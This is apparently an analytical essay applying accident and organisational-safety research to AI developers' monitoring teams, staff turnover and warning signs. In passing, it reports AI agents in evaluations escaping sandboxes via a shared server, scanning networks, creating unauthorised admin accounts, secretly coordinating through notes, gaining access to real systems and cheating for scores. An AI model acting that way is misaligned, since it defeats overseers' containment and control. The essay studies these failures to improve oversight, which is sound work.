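While Perrow was explaining why disasters happen, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers around the University of California, Berkeley, were asking why some organisations do hazardous work with few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and called such organisations high-reliability organisations.

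Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the findings as five habits. Members are preoccupied with failure, so they treat a near miss as evidence about the state of the system. They are reluctant to accept simple explanations, and they pay close attention to front-line work. They prepare to recover from surprises as well as to prevent them. In a crisis, they let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

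The best-known example comes from an aircraft carrier's flight deck, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The sailor who sees the danger can also act on it, which removes two of the five steps in a warning. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can only decide to abort, which is almost always safe. Aborting a landing at a busy airport is riskier because the pilot can fly into the path of another aircraft.

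Stopping an AI evaluation is usually more like waving off a plane that is about to land on an aircraft carrier. It loses some time and computing power, but a junior responder can do it safely without understanding the whole system. Restarting requires more knowledge. Whoever restarted OpenAI's hacking evaluations on 7 July needed to know what agents had been doing elsewhere in the company.

### Can good organisation prevent these accidents?

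Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagreed about whether accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. The researchers argued that they are not, because some systems that seemed to fit that description had run safely for decades, such as aircraft carriers that land jets on a moving deck every day. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, collected alarming near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons and argued that they fitted Perrow's pessimism better. But no weapon had detonated by accident, so a reader could take the same near misses as proof of either luck or working defences. Leveson and colleagues complain that the two camps had no way to settle the dispute, because each could fit the other's examples into its own theory.

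They also think both camps misdescribed the systems they were arguing about. Perrow's chart puts aircraft in the dangerous corner, though commercial flying is very safe, and mining in a much safer one, though mining has killed many people. Perrow himself admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. The high-reliability researchers similarly misjudged air traffic control. It is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, so its record does not show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

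On this view, a system's complexity and tightness of coupling are mostly design choices, and those choices often matter more than the habits of the people who run it. I find this more useful than either original position. The Artifactory server that many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared was one such choice. It coupled the sandboxes and let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others, until OpenAI removed the server after 20 July.

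Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced normal signal noise as they unfolded, and its software followed its instructions by treating that signal as touchdown and shutting off the engines. Likewise, a warning can get lost as it passes between people in an organisation, even if each of them is diligent.

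The carriers' example is also hard to copy. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini described organisations whose members knew almost everything technical about their work, and most changes to carrier flying came gradually over some 75 years. In peacetime, a captain loses little by calling off flying in bad weather, so safety rarely competes with anything else. An AI developer has none of these advantages. Naval crews do rotate constantly, which suggests that an organisation can take in a steady flow of newcomers and keep a good safety record, at least where the job stays much the same.

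### Westrum's three kinds of organisation

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information to gain power, and those who report bad news are likely to suffer for it. In a bureaucratic organisation, people aren't punished for reporting bad news, but each department protects its own area, and nobody acts on a warning that falls outside all of them. In a generative organisation, managers look for bad news, train people to report it and investigate the cause when something fails.

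One case in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) shows how a warning can be lost without anyone silencing the person who raised it, though the paper does not use Westrum's labels. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department then changed its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

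The July 2026 incident, as OpenAI describes it, looks most like Westrum's bureaucratic type, because different staff held information that did not pass between them. This judgement covers only one incident, and a large company can be generative in one team and pathological in another. Westrum's types are also easiest to apply after a failure, when everyone knows whose warning was right. Separate research examines why employees keep quiet in the first place.

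### Do AI developers fit the pattern?

Barkett and colleagues think the conditions behind earlier disasters are already present at AI developers. They base this on four mechanisms from the literature, including work by Vaughan and Dekker. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. A run of successes gives false assurance. Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it. Independent oversight weakens as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate.

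The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of weak oversight. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after faulty sensor readings led their software to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had let the software act more forcefully while relying on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the American aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

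Barkett and colleagues then look for the same four mechanisms in AI. They cite the race among a few companies, the habit of treating good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, the public resignations of safety researchers, and the fact that developers write and enforce most of their own safety rules. The parallels are all plausible, but some are better supported than others. Structural secrecy is the best supported, because OpenAI has admitted that its leaders in July lacked information other staff had. The claim that oversight has eroded is the weakest, because outside oversight barely existed in the first place, and Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic.

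The paper acknowledges that its evidence is consistent with normalisation but does not prove it. Developers who revise their safety policies may be lowering their standards, or they may be learning. The paper proposes checking whether a company's revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest that it is normalising risk. Nobody can settle this from a single revision, but the public histories of these policies are long enough to begin testing it.

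A more basic problem is that deviance can only be judged against a standard. NASA's engineers began with a design that allowed no erosion, so anyone could measure how far they had departed from it. AI developers have few settled standards. Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes things worse, because whatever companies do becomes the norm. They may be right, but the lack of standards also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any practice could count as a deviation from an unwritten standard. The theory works best where a developer has set its own clear limit, as OpenAI did when it barred agents from the internet.

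The hazard also changes with each AI model. Shuttle flights all used much the same joint, so a safe flight was at least weak evidence about the next one. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so safe tests of the old model are much weaker evidence about the new one. Past success therefore justifies even less confidence at an AI developer than it did at NASA. However, people take time to accept deviations as normal. NASA had more than four years between the first damaged O-ring and the disaster, while OpenAI had about two months between the first note on the message board and the attack. The events of those two months look more like confusion over something new than a slow relaxation of standards, although staff had long been used to models that cheat.

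Downer's concept of an epistemic accident, one that results from a reasonable belief that turns out to be false, may suit new technology better. He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems. He applies the term to a 1988 accident in which a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight. Engineers had good grounds for believing that cracks in the metal would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that straps in the fuselage would stop any tear from spreading. Both beliefs proved false when tiny cracks between rivets suddenly joined up. The belief that agents in separate sandboxes would act separately may also have been a reasonable mistake in early May, but by the end of that month a team at OpenAI had seen evidence against it.

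Kroll and colleagues assume that AI is less exceptional than its developers think. Safety depends on how people, incentives and technology work together, so a company cannot secure it by improving the model alone. They draw six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, are always rushing, discourage bad news, assume a system is safe because its parts are, and push responsibility down to operators and users. Their example of rushing is Chernobyl. Managers there delayed a safety test for hours to keep supplying electricity to factories, and the late shift that finally ran it did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state.

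Many large technology companies employ site reliability engineers to keep online services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds this "error budget", they delay new features. Engineers then don't have to win the argument each time. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule uses the same idea. But as Kroll and colleagues admit, the error budget works partly because downtime costs the company money. A pause for safety often protects people outside the company, so its leaders have less reason to keep to such an agreement when a launch is due.

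The Hugging Face incident supports the argument that parts which are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Artifactory was doing a useful job, and letting it download packages was reasonable until it was put within reach of agents that were looking for a way out. The comparison with older industries is weaker here, though, because the filter and the valves at Three Mile Island failed together by bad luck, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for combinations of flaws, kept the ones that worked and shared them with each other. Perrow's calculation assumes that combinations occur at random, so it would underestimate the risk from a system that searches for them.

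### Hindsight and the missing cases

All of these theories rest largely on accounts that people wrote after they knew the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told a particular outcome thought it had been more likely from the start than people who were told nothing. Accident investigators also know the outcome, so they may overestimate how likely the disaster seemed beforehand.

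The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote or did at the time. Thiokol's engineers objected to the launch before Challenger flew, so their objection was already a warning at the time.

Studying only disasters can also make a habit look dangerous when it makes no difference to the risk. Suppose that staff ignore some alarms at 900 of 1,000 chemical plants, and that ten plants explode, including nine where staff ignored alarms. An investigator who reads only the ten reports will conclude that ignoring alarms is dangerous. But the explosion rate is 1% in both groups (9 of the 900 plants where staff ignored alarms and 1 of the other 100). The investigator could discover this only by visiting plants where nothing happened.

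Most of the evidence described so far has this weakness. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, but that doesn't show how often such habits end in disaster. They acknowledge that their own three cases can't show this either. The high-reliability researchers instead studied organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many organisations with the same five habits had suffered accidents anyway. Much of the case against staff cuts and reorganisations rests on the inquiries into the Texas City refinery, the Longford gas plant and the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, and each of these also began with a disaster.

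Leaving out the uneventful cases can also hide a danger, as it did with Challenger. Before the launch, the discussion of temperature concentrated on flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at 53°F but also at 75°F (24°C), so cold did not seem to matter much. The link to cold became much clearer when the Rogers Commission later plotted every flight, including those with no damage. All four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

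AI developers could make this kind of comparison more easily than NASA, because they can keep detailed logs of harmless runs as well as harmful ones. OpenAI is already reviewing its agents' past activity. If it counted how often staff saw similar signs, let the run continue and no harm followed, outsiders could judge whether the advice of 27 June was an unusual lapse or ordinary practice that happened to end badly.

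## Do inexperienced staff miss warning signs?

Newcomers probably do miss some signs that experienced colleagues would catch, but this doesn't necessarily cause more harm. The best evidence comes from hospitals, many of which take in a large group of new doctors on the same date each year. The largest review of these changeovers found no average rise in deaths. But new doctors are supervised and mostly treat illnesses that are already understood, and a newcomer reading an AI agent's logs at night may have neither advantage.

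### What a newcomer may lack

A new member of a monitoring team may not know what is normal, what happened in past incidents or whom to tell, and may lack the standing to stop work. Each gap affects a different stage of noticing and acting on a warning, and a long career elsewhere fills only some of them. The entries below are rough judgements, and individuals will vary.

| What may be missing | Steps it affects | Experienced hire from another company | Employee moved from another team |
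|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of what is normal | Noticing, understanding | Knows similar systems, but not this one | Knows the company's systems, but perhaps not how models behave in tests |
| Knowledge of past incidents | Understanding | Knows other companies' incidents | Knows the ones that colleagues talked about |
| Knowledge of whom to tell | Passing on, reaching someone with the decision right | Has almost none at first | Usually knows whom to ask |
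| Standing to stop work | Acting | Has a reputation, but not yet with these colleagues | Has colleagues' trust, but perhaps not in the new field |

A company can quickly give new staff some of what they need to respond to warning signs. An up-to-date contact list shows them whom to call, and a rule that on-call responders may end experiments gives them that authority from their first day, though it won't necessarily make them confident enough to stop a senior researcher's run. Learning what is normal usually takes much longer.

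### How experts recognise trouble

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies make decisions under pressure. The researchers expected each commander to compare two options, but most considered only one. The commanders recognised the type of fire from more than a decade of experience, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. The same experience helped them notice when a house was likely to collapse.

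Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had worked only with adults might therefore have found a dangerous sign reassuring. A follow-up confirmed the findings at a second hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses.

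Experienced staff can know warning signs that nobody has written down, and careful interviews can uncover some of them. But research based on such interviews mostly studies people whose colleagues already consider them experts. It explains how they succeed but doesn't measure how many more signs a newcomer would miss.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for showing how often intuition fails, worked with Klein to find out when it deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which are observable signs that are reliably related to what happens next. People must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Caring for sick infants and fighting house fires largely meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Philip Tetlock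 tested experts' political forecasts over many years and found that they were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A reviewer who keeps closing alerts as false alarms, and never hears what happened next, could likewise mistake the lack of feedback for proof of good judgement.

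### What happens when hospitals take in new doctors

Studies of hospital changeovers avoid one weakness of accident inquiries, because they also count the patients who came to no harm. Each summer in the United States, experienced trainee doctors leave, new ones arrive and many of the rest move up to unfamiliar roles. The changeover involves more than 100,000 trainees, and the harm it supposedly does to patients is known as the "July effect".

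*July Effect* (Young, Ranji and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 39 studies that compared the yearly changeover of trainee doctors with another period or a control group. Deaths rose in five of the 11 higher-quality studies that measured them, but in only one of the 16 lower-quality ones. Estimates in those five studies ranged from a 4.3% rise in the risk of death to a 34% rise in the odds. The review concluded that deaths do increase, but could not establish how large the risk was or what caused it. Medical errors are closer to missed warnings than deaths are, but only six studies measured them, all of lower quality.

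Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in a later review, *Reassessing the July Effect*. They found 113 studies published by December 2019, 92 of which reported no July effect. They combined the 49 studies with usable data on deaths and got an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05), where 1 means no difference. Excluding the weakest studies barely changed the result (1.02, 0.96 to 1.08). They also analysed 5.98 million patient records and found no effect on how often patients returned to hospital within 30 days.

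Zogg and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing because they had many more studies and estimated the size of the effect, whereas Young and colleagues mostly counted how many studies had found one. Counting is misleading when studies are too small to detect an effect, and detecting even a 10% rise in deaths takes about 48,000 patients. A small average effect is still possible. If 2.7% of patients normally die, an odds ratio of 1.05 would raise that to about 2.83%, or roughly one extra death per 800 patients.

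The average could also hide harm in particular places. *A Nationwide Study of the “July Effect” Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage*, which used American data from 2018, found higher odds of severe bleeding after childbirth in the first half of the training year. The odds were highest from October to December, when the newest doctors had been at work for months. One suggested explanation is that trainees have more freedom and less supervision by then, though the study could not test this.

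Supervision may also explain why many studies find no effect. Researchers in Boston compared outcomes across 470,000 heart procedures and found that patients were no more likely to die in summer, when new staff arrive, than in spring. According to AONL's *Study debunks 'July effect'*, they noted that heart surgeons work in teams and supervise new arrivals closely. Hospitals also know when new staff will start and can prepare.

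None of this shows that new doctors notice as much as experienced ones. A trainee may miss a sign that a nurse or senior doctor catches an hour later, and the patient survives. The lesson for an AI developer is that a newcomer's mistakes do less damage when somebody else checks the same evidence, which doesn't happen when the newcomer is the only responder at night.

*Rate of undesirable events at beginning of academic year* (Haller, Myles and colleagues, 2009) helps to separate general experience from knowledge of a particular workplace. It examined 19,560 patients anaesthetised by trainees new to a Melbourne hospital. Young and colleagues report that undesirable events were as common with fifth-year trainees as with the most junior, so four more years of medicine had not made up for being new to the hospital. Haller and his colleagues suggested that knowledge of the working environment,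 teamwork and communication might contribute. The study covered only one hospital, but its result supports treating industry veterans as newcomers during their first months at an AI developer.

Some of that local knowledge may be quick to teach. At the British hospital described in *‘From scared to prepared’*, new doctors reported 96 mistakes and other incidents in 2008, when some did not attend an induction course. In 2009, when all 39 attended, they reported 52. The doctors reported their own mistakes, and a different group started each year, so the course may not have caused the whole drop.

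### When experience misleads

Long experience can make a bad situation look normal, as it did with NASA's O-rings. A newcomer might ask why AI agents are leaving notes for one another after a veteran has stopped finding it strange. This argument is plausible, but it is much easier to give examples of the effect than to measure it. The question also helps only if the newcomer raises it with someone who will take it seriously, which is harder for newcomers to do.

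A more fundamental objection is that nobody has had practice with behaviour that AI agents show for the first time. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. The firefighters may have fought hundreds of fires without learning how such a building behaves. OpenAI's responders were in a similar position when agents secretly cooperated.

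Experts can notice that something is wrong even if they haven't seen the problem before. Klein regards the ability to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar as a sign of expertise. Some doctors, for example, can tell that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and then search deliberately for the cause. This takes long experience of ordinary cases, which a monitoring team could get from thousands of uneventful runs.

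Kahneman is more worried about professionals who apply their skills to problems they have not mastered, without realising it. An experienced responder might confidently mistake a new problem for a familiar one. Whether this happens depends partly on the person and partly on whether the team accepts "I have never seen this before" as a good enough reason to escalate. Even an accurate sense of what is normal can become outdated when a new model arrives.

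### Which experience matters at an AI developer

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. It is therefore too vague to say that a monitoring team needs "experienced" people.

To fully understand OpenAI's message board, a team would have needed knowledge of security, alignment and evaluations. A security specialist would recognise a port sweep or an unauthorised administrator account, but might find neither surprising during a hacking test. An alignment researcher would know how far models may go to get a better score, but might not realise how much of a network a compromised software server can reach. Someone who runs evaluations should know what the sandbox is meant to allow and which tasks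 are impossible, but might worry more about an invalid score than about an intruder.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports this. In July 2026, the company reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run in an outside organisation's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. The environment had internet access by mistake, and the models, which had been told that it was simulated, may have explained away evidence that their targets were real. A security specialist could have closed the connection, but anticipating how the models would interpret it would have required knowledge of models.

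More experienced staff would not have caught warning signs in records that nobody examined. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, automated tools reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company began the investigation that led to the July report only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

Anthropic also describes a clearer case of people misreading warnings. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how experienced the reviewers were. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so overwork is at least as plausible an explanation as inexperience. The company is now tightening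 its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects reviewers to work more closely with each environment's owner, who should know its normal behaviour.

### Rapid growth and borrowed staff

A company that doubles its headcount in a year has at least half its staff in their first year. If it grows from 100 people to 200 and nobody leaves, 100 of them are new. If 20 of the original staff leave and the company still reaches 200, 120 are new, or 60%. If the company grows at a constant percentage rate and nobody leaves, about 29% of the staff have been there less than six months.

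Supervision seems to protect hospitals from newcomers' mistakes, so the share of newcomers on a team matters. When half of a team is new, each veteran has one newcomer to supervise. In a team of 200 that is 60% new, there are only 80 veterans for 120 newcomers, too few for one-to-one supervision even if the veterans did nothing else. If a manager filled two-person shifts at random from a team that was half new, about a quarter of the shifts would have nobody with a year's experience. The share of newcomers on the team matters more than the share across the company, because a developer can double in size while its monitoring team barely changes, or the reverse.

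Developers also recruit people without a background in safety. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post for safeguards roles, asked for a strong background in machine learning but added "No specific safety experience needed". This is reasonable in a young field, where requiring experience would exclude many capable people, but it means new recruits may have to learn on the job what a warning looks like.

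In 2026 Anthropic went further and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The security team began this company-wide effort in early April, before the July incidents, because it believed the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

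Most of the results Anthropic lists came from engineering work with a clear goal, such as blocking outbound network traffic by default, removing unnecessary access to sensitive systems and retiring old infrastructure. A good product engineer can do much of this under a specialist's direction, and someone else can check whether it worked. Deciding whether an odd line in an agent's log is dangerous requires a different skill, and Anthropic does not say that it gave the engineers that job. The engineers also had the advantage over outside recruits of already knowing the company and its people.

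Anthropic admits that the security work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. This gap in coverage is weak evidence about the engineers' competence. The bigger drawback of borrowing staff is that they could return to building products once their team had met its exit criteria, just as they were becoming familiar with the security work.

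## What is lost when safety staff leave?

The engineers Anthropic lent to its security teams in 2026 later returned to product work, but colleagues could still ask them what an odd result had meant. Someone who leaves the company is harder to ask, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from answering. The company certainly loses knowledge this way, but it is less clear that the loss causes many missed warnings, because studies of turnover find fairly small average effects and AI developers publish almost nothing about who stays and who leaves.

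### What goes missing

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who spent much of his career on industrial safety, kept seeing companies repeat accidents. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he argued that organisations have no memory of their own, so lessons are lost when the people who remember them leave. Typically, a company adds a rule after an accident. Years later, when everyone who remembers the accident has left, a new manager sees an expensive precaution with no obvious purpose and drops it, and the accident happens again. Even a careful manager can make this mistake, because no accident happens whether the rule is working or unnecessary.

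Unfinished work is even easier to lose, because often nobody has written it down. For example, a researcher might tell the infrastructure team twice that a monitor is dropping some of its logs, plan to ask again next month, and then resign. Her ticket would stay open under a deactivated account, and the team would take her silence to mean that the problem had gone away.

Some teams stay in contact only because two people get along. If the one alignment researcher who regularly talks to the security staff leaves, the two teams no longer hear each other's half-formed worries, even if both are still fully staffed. At OpenAI in 2026, researchers and security staff each knew things the other group needed to know, but nobody has shown that a departure had ended contact between them.

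A successor may also lack credibility with managers. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows how often that person's worries turn out to be real, but cannot yet know this about a replacement. This matters less when the replacement comes from inside the company. WIRED reports that Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2024 and that her successor, Johannes Heidecke, had been at the company since 2021. Heidecke left in July 2026.

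Finally, the people who stay may conclude that speaking up is pointless. Departures can also remove the people most likely to speak up. In his classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"), and that easy exit can weaken voice. His starting example was the Nigerian railway, which had less reason to improve after its most demanding customers, who would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. Likewise, if the most worried safety staff are the first to leave an AI developer, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

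But Hirschman also thought that a credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin applies the same reasoning to AI developers. He argues that public objections and resignations have worked surprisingly well, partly because companies fear losing staff they need and failing to recruit more. That fear only helps if the company needs the person and the person objects before leaving.

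There isn't much evidence that departures silence those who stay. After many important colleagues left OpenAI, safety researcher Rosie Campbell resigned too in late 2024, citing a change in the company's culture since their departure (TweakTown, *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*). When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, senior colleagues who were staying openly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Dismissals may have a different effect. Three researchers OpenAI fired that autumn said they feared the firings had discouraged open disagreement (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*).

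### How quickly witnesses disappear

Suppose everyone at a company sees an incident, and 25% of staff leave each year. After three years, about 42% of the witnesses are still there (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). If the company replaces each leaver and doesn't grow, the witnesses make up 42% of its staff. If its headcount doubles every year, it has eight times as many people after three years, and the witnesses make up only about 5% of staff (0.42 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.05).

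| Years after the incident | Witnesses still at the company | Witnesses as a share of staff, if headcount doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 38% |
| 2 | 56% | 14% |
| 3 | 42% | 5% |

In this example, growth reduces the share of witnesses more than departures do. Even if nobody left, doubling the staff every year for three years would reduce witnesses to 12.5% of staff. A randomly chosen team of ten would almost certainly include a witness in the company that didn't grow, but would have only about a 42% chance of including one in the company that doubled every year. The remaining witnesses can still help if newer staff know who they are.

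Usually only a few people understand an incident well, so each departure matters more. If one person knows why a safeguard exists, there is a 58% chance that nobody does three years later. If three people know, the chance falls to 0.58³, or about 19%. Sharing the knowledge with two more people helps a lot, but only if the three leave independently of one another. Close colleagues often don't, because they share a manager and the same frustrations, and may all get offers from the same rival.

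Actual annual turnover may be lower than 25%. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. That works out to losing about 11% and 18% of staff a year. These figures cover whole companies, so they don't show how long people stay on safety or monitoring teams.

### Texas City: new leaders and old warnings

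On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The overflow went to a blowdown drum, an old type of vessel that vented vapour into the open air instead of burning it in a flare. A vapour cloud formed and caught fire near temporary offices. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, published its final report on the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2007. The refinery had belonged to Amoco, whose safety standards called for phasing out blowdown drums of the kind used there. Yet when the drum wore out in 1997, Amoco replaced it with another of the same design, which BP took over when the companies merged at the end of 1998. Vapour releases and other incidents involving the drum dated back to the mid-1990s,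 and later proposals to connect it to a flare were not carried out.

The board also described frequent changes in the refinery's leadership after the merger. This plausibly explains some of the neglect, since replacing old equipment takes years and a manager who expects to leave the job soon has little to gain from starting. BP had also failed to assess how changes in people and organisation might affect safety, and had cut the refinery's training staff from 28 to eight.

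Lost memory does not explain the final months well, however. Consultants surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion and reported that they had never seen a site where the notion "I could die today" was so real. Other audits and studies had also found serious problems. The board judged that managers at all levels had typically responded "too little and too late". The managers had not forgotten these warnings, some of which were only weeks old. The board also blamed cost cutting, pressure to keep producing, and a habit of judging safety by the number of minor injuries. Turnover among leaders probably made it harder to fix the drum, but a long-serving manager with the same budget might also have left it in place.

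### How much harm does turnover do?

Two large 2013 reviews combined earlier research on turnover and performance. In *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, Park and Shaw found an average correlation of −0.15, so organisations with higher turnover tended to do slightly worse. In *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, Hancock, Allen and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.03 across 48 samples, though it was considerably stronger under some conditions.

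If turnover and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.15 means that about 55% of the half of organisations with lower turnover would perform better than the typical organisation, compared with 45% of the half with higher turnover. With a correlation of −0.03, the figures would be about 51% and 49%.

Park and Shaw found that the correlation between turnover and organisational performance was −0.15 when people chose to leave and −0.17 when staff were cut. It was almost zero for dismissals, presumably because some of the people dismissed were doing their jobs badly. These correlations don't show that turnover caused worse performance, since people also leave organisations that are already failing. Performance was also measured mostly by sales, profits and productivity, all of which could be excellent in a year when a company lost its best safety researchers.

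*Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) examines why turnover hurts some workplaces more than others, using four years of data from 268 stores of one retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but this was not true of stores whose managers insisted on the chain's standard procedures. Strict procedures seem to have preserved knowledge that departing staff would otherwise have taken with them.

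Strict procedures can help a monitoring team with some of its work when staff leave. A responder in her first week can follow a rule to pause a run after 30 minutes without knowing its history. Procedures help less with warning signs their writers didn't anticipate, and not at all if a new manager drops a rule because its purpose is no longer clear.

Hospital studies have linked staff turnover to patient harm. *Concurrent and Lagged Effects of Registered Nurse Turnover and Staffing on Unit-Acquired Pressure Ulcers* (Park, Boyle and colleagues, 2014) found that when nurse turnover rose by 10 percentage points, the odds of a patient developing a pressure ulcer rose by 4% in the next quarter. Nurses can often prevent these ulcers by noticing early changes in a patient's skin. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts in England* (Moscelli and colleagues, 2024) linked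 a typical-sized rise in nurse turnover (one standard deviation) to about 35 extra deaths per 100,000 admissions. Though the added risk to each patient is small, it would mean many deaths across a national health service. Both studies were observational, so other problems on a ward could have both driven nurses away and harmed patients.

Higher turnover does not always go with worse outcomes. *Impact of Nursing Unit Turnover on Patient Outcomes in Hospitals* (Bae, Mark and Fried, 2010) compared American nursing units and found that those with low turnover had fewer patient falls than those with none, although units with moderate turnover learned less as a group. The result for falls could be due to chance, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something like it.

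### Why some turnover may help

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by the American organisation theorist James March, presents a simple model of how an organisation learns. The model's world consists of 30 questions, each with a right answer of +1 or −1. In the standard version, 50 people each hold a belief of +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) on every question. The organisation also has a "code", a set of official answers that stands for its rules and accepted wisdom.

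In each round, people switch to the code's answers with a fixed probability. The code then tends to change to match the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than its answers. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even if some of the answers are wrong. March found that organisations ended up knowing more when members adopted the code slowly, because people who still disagreed with it could correct it.

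He then added turnover by replacing some people in each round with newcomers who held random beliefs. On average, a newcomer knew less than the person who left, but the code already contained most of what the veteran knew, and the newcomer might happen to be right about something everyone else had wrong. When members learned the code quickly, moderate turnover improved the organisation's knowledge. Too much turnover lowered it, because people left before their knowledge was added to the code.

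Turnover helped more when March let the right answers change over time in his simulation. Without newcomers, everyone came to agree and the organisation's knowledge slowly went out of date, but having some newcomers kept it adapting. AI developers are in a similar position, since what was true of last year's models may not be true of this year's.

The model assumes that people who are better informed than the code can be identified, which is generous, especially for warnings. When a newcomer thinks a pattern in the logs looks wrong, colleagues can't know in advance that the newcomer is right. The model also leaves out open concerns and personal contacts. When the researcher with the unfinished complaint about missing logs resigns, what she knew has never been in the code, and a newcomer's random beliefs are unlikely to supply it.

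### Who has left AI developers, and why

OpenAI lost much of its early safety staff in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo told the magazine that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work, and that only about 16 remained.

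Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on policy for AGI, also left OpenAI in October (Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wrote that no leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, so the field kept the expertise that OpenAI lost.

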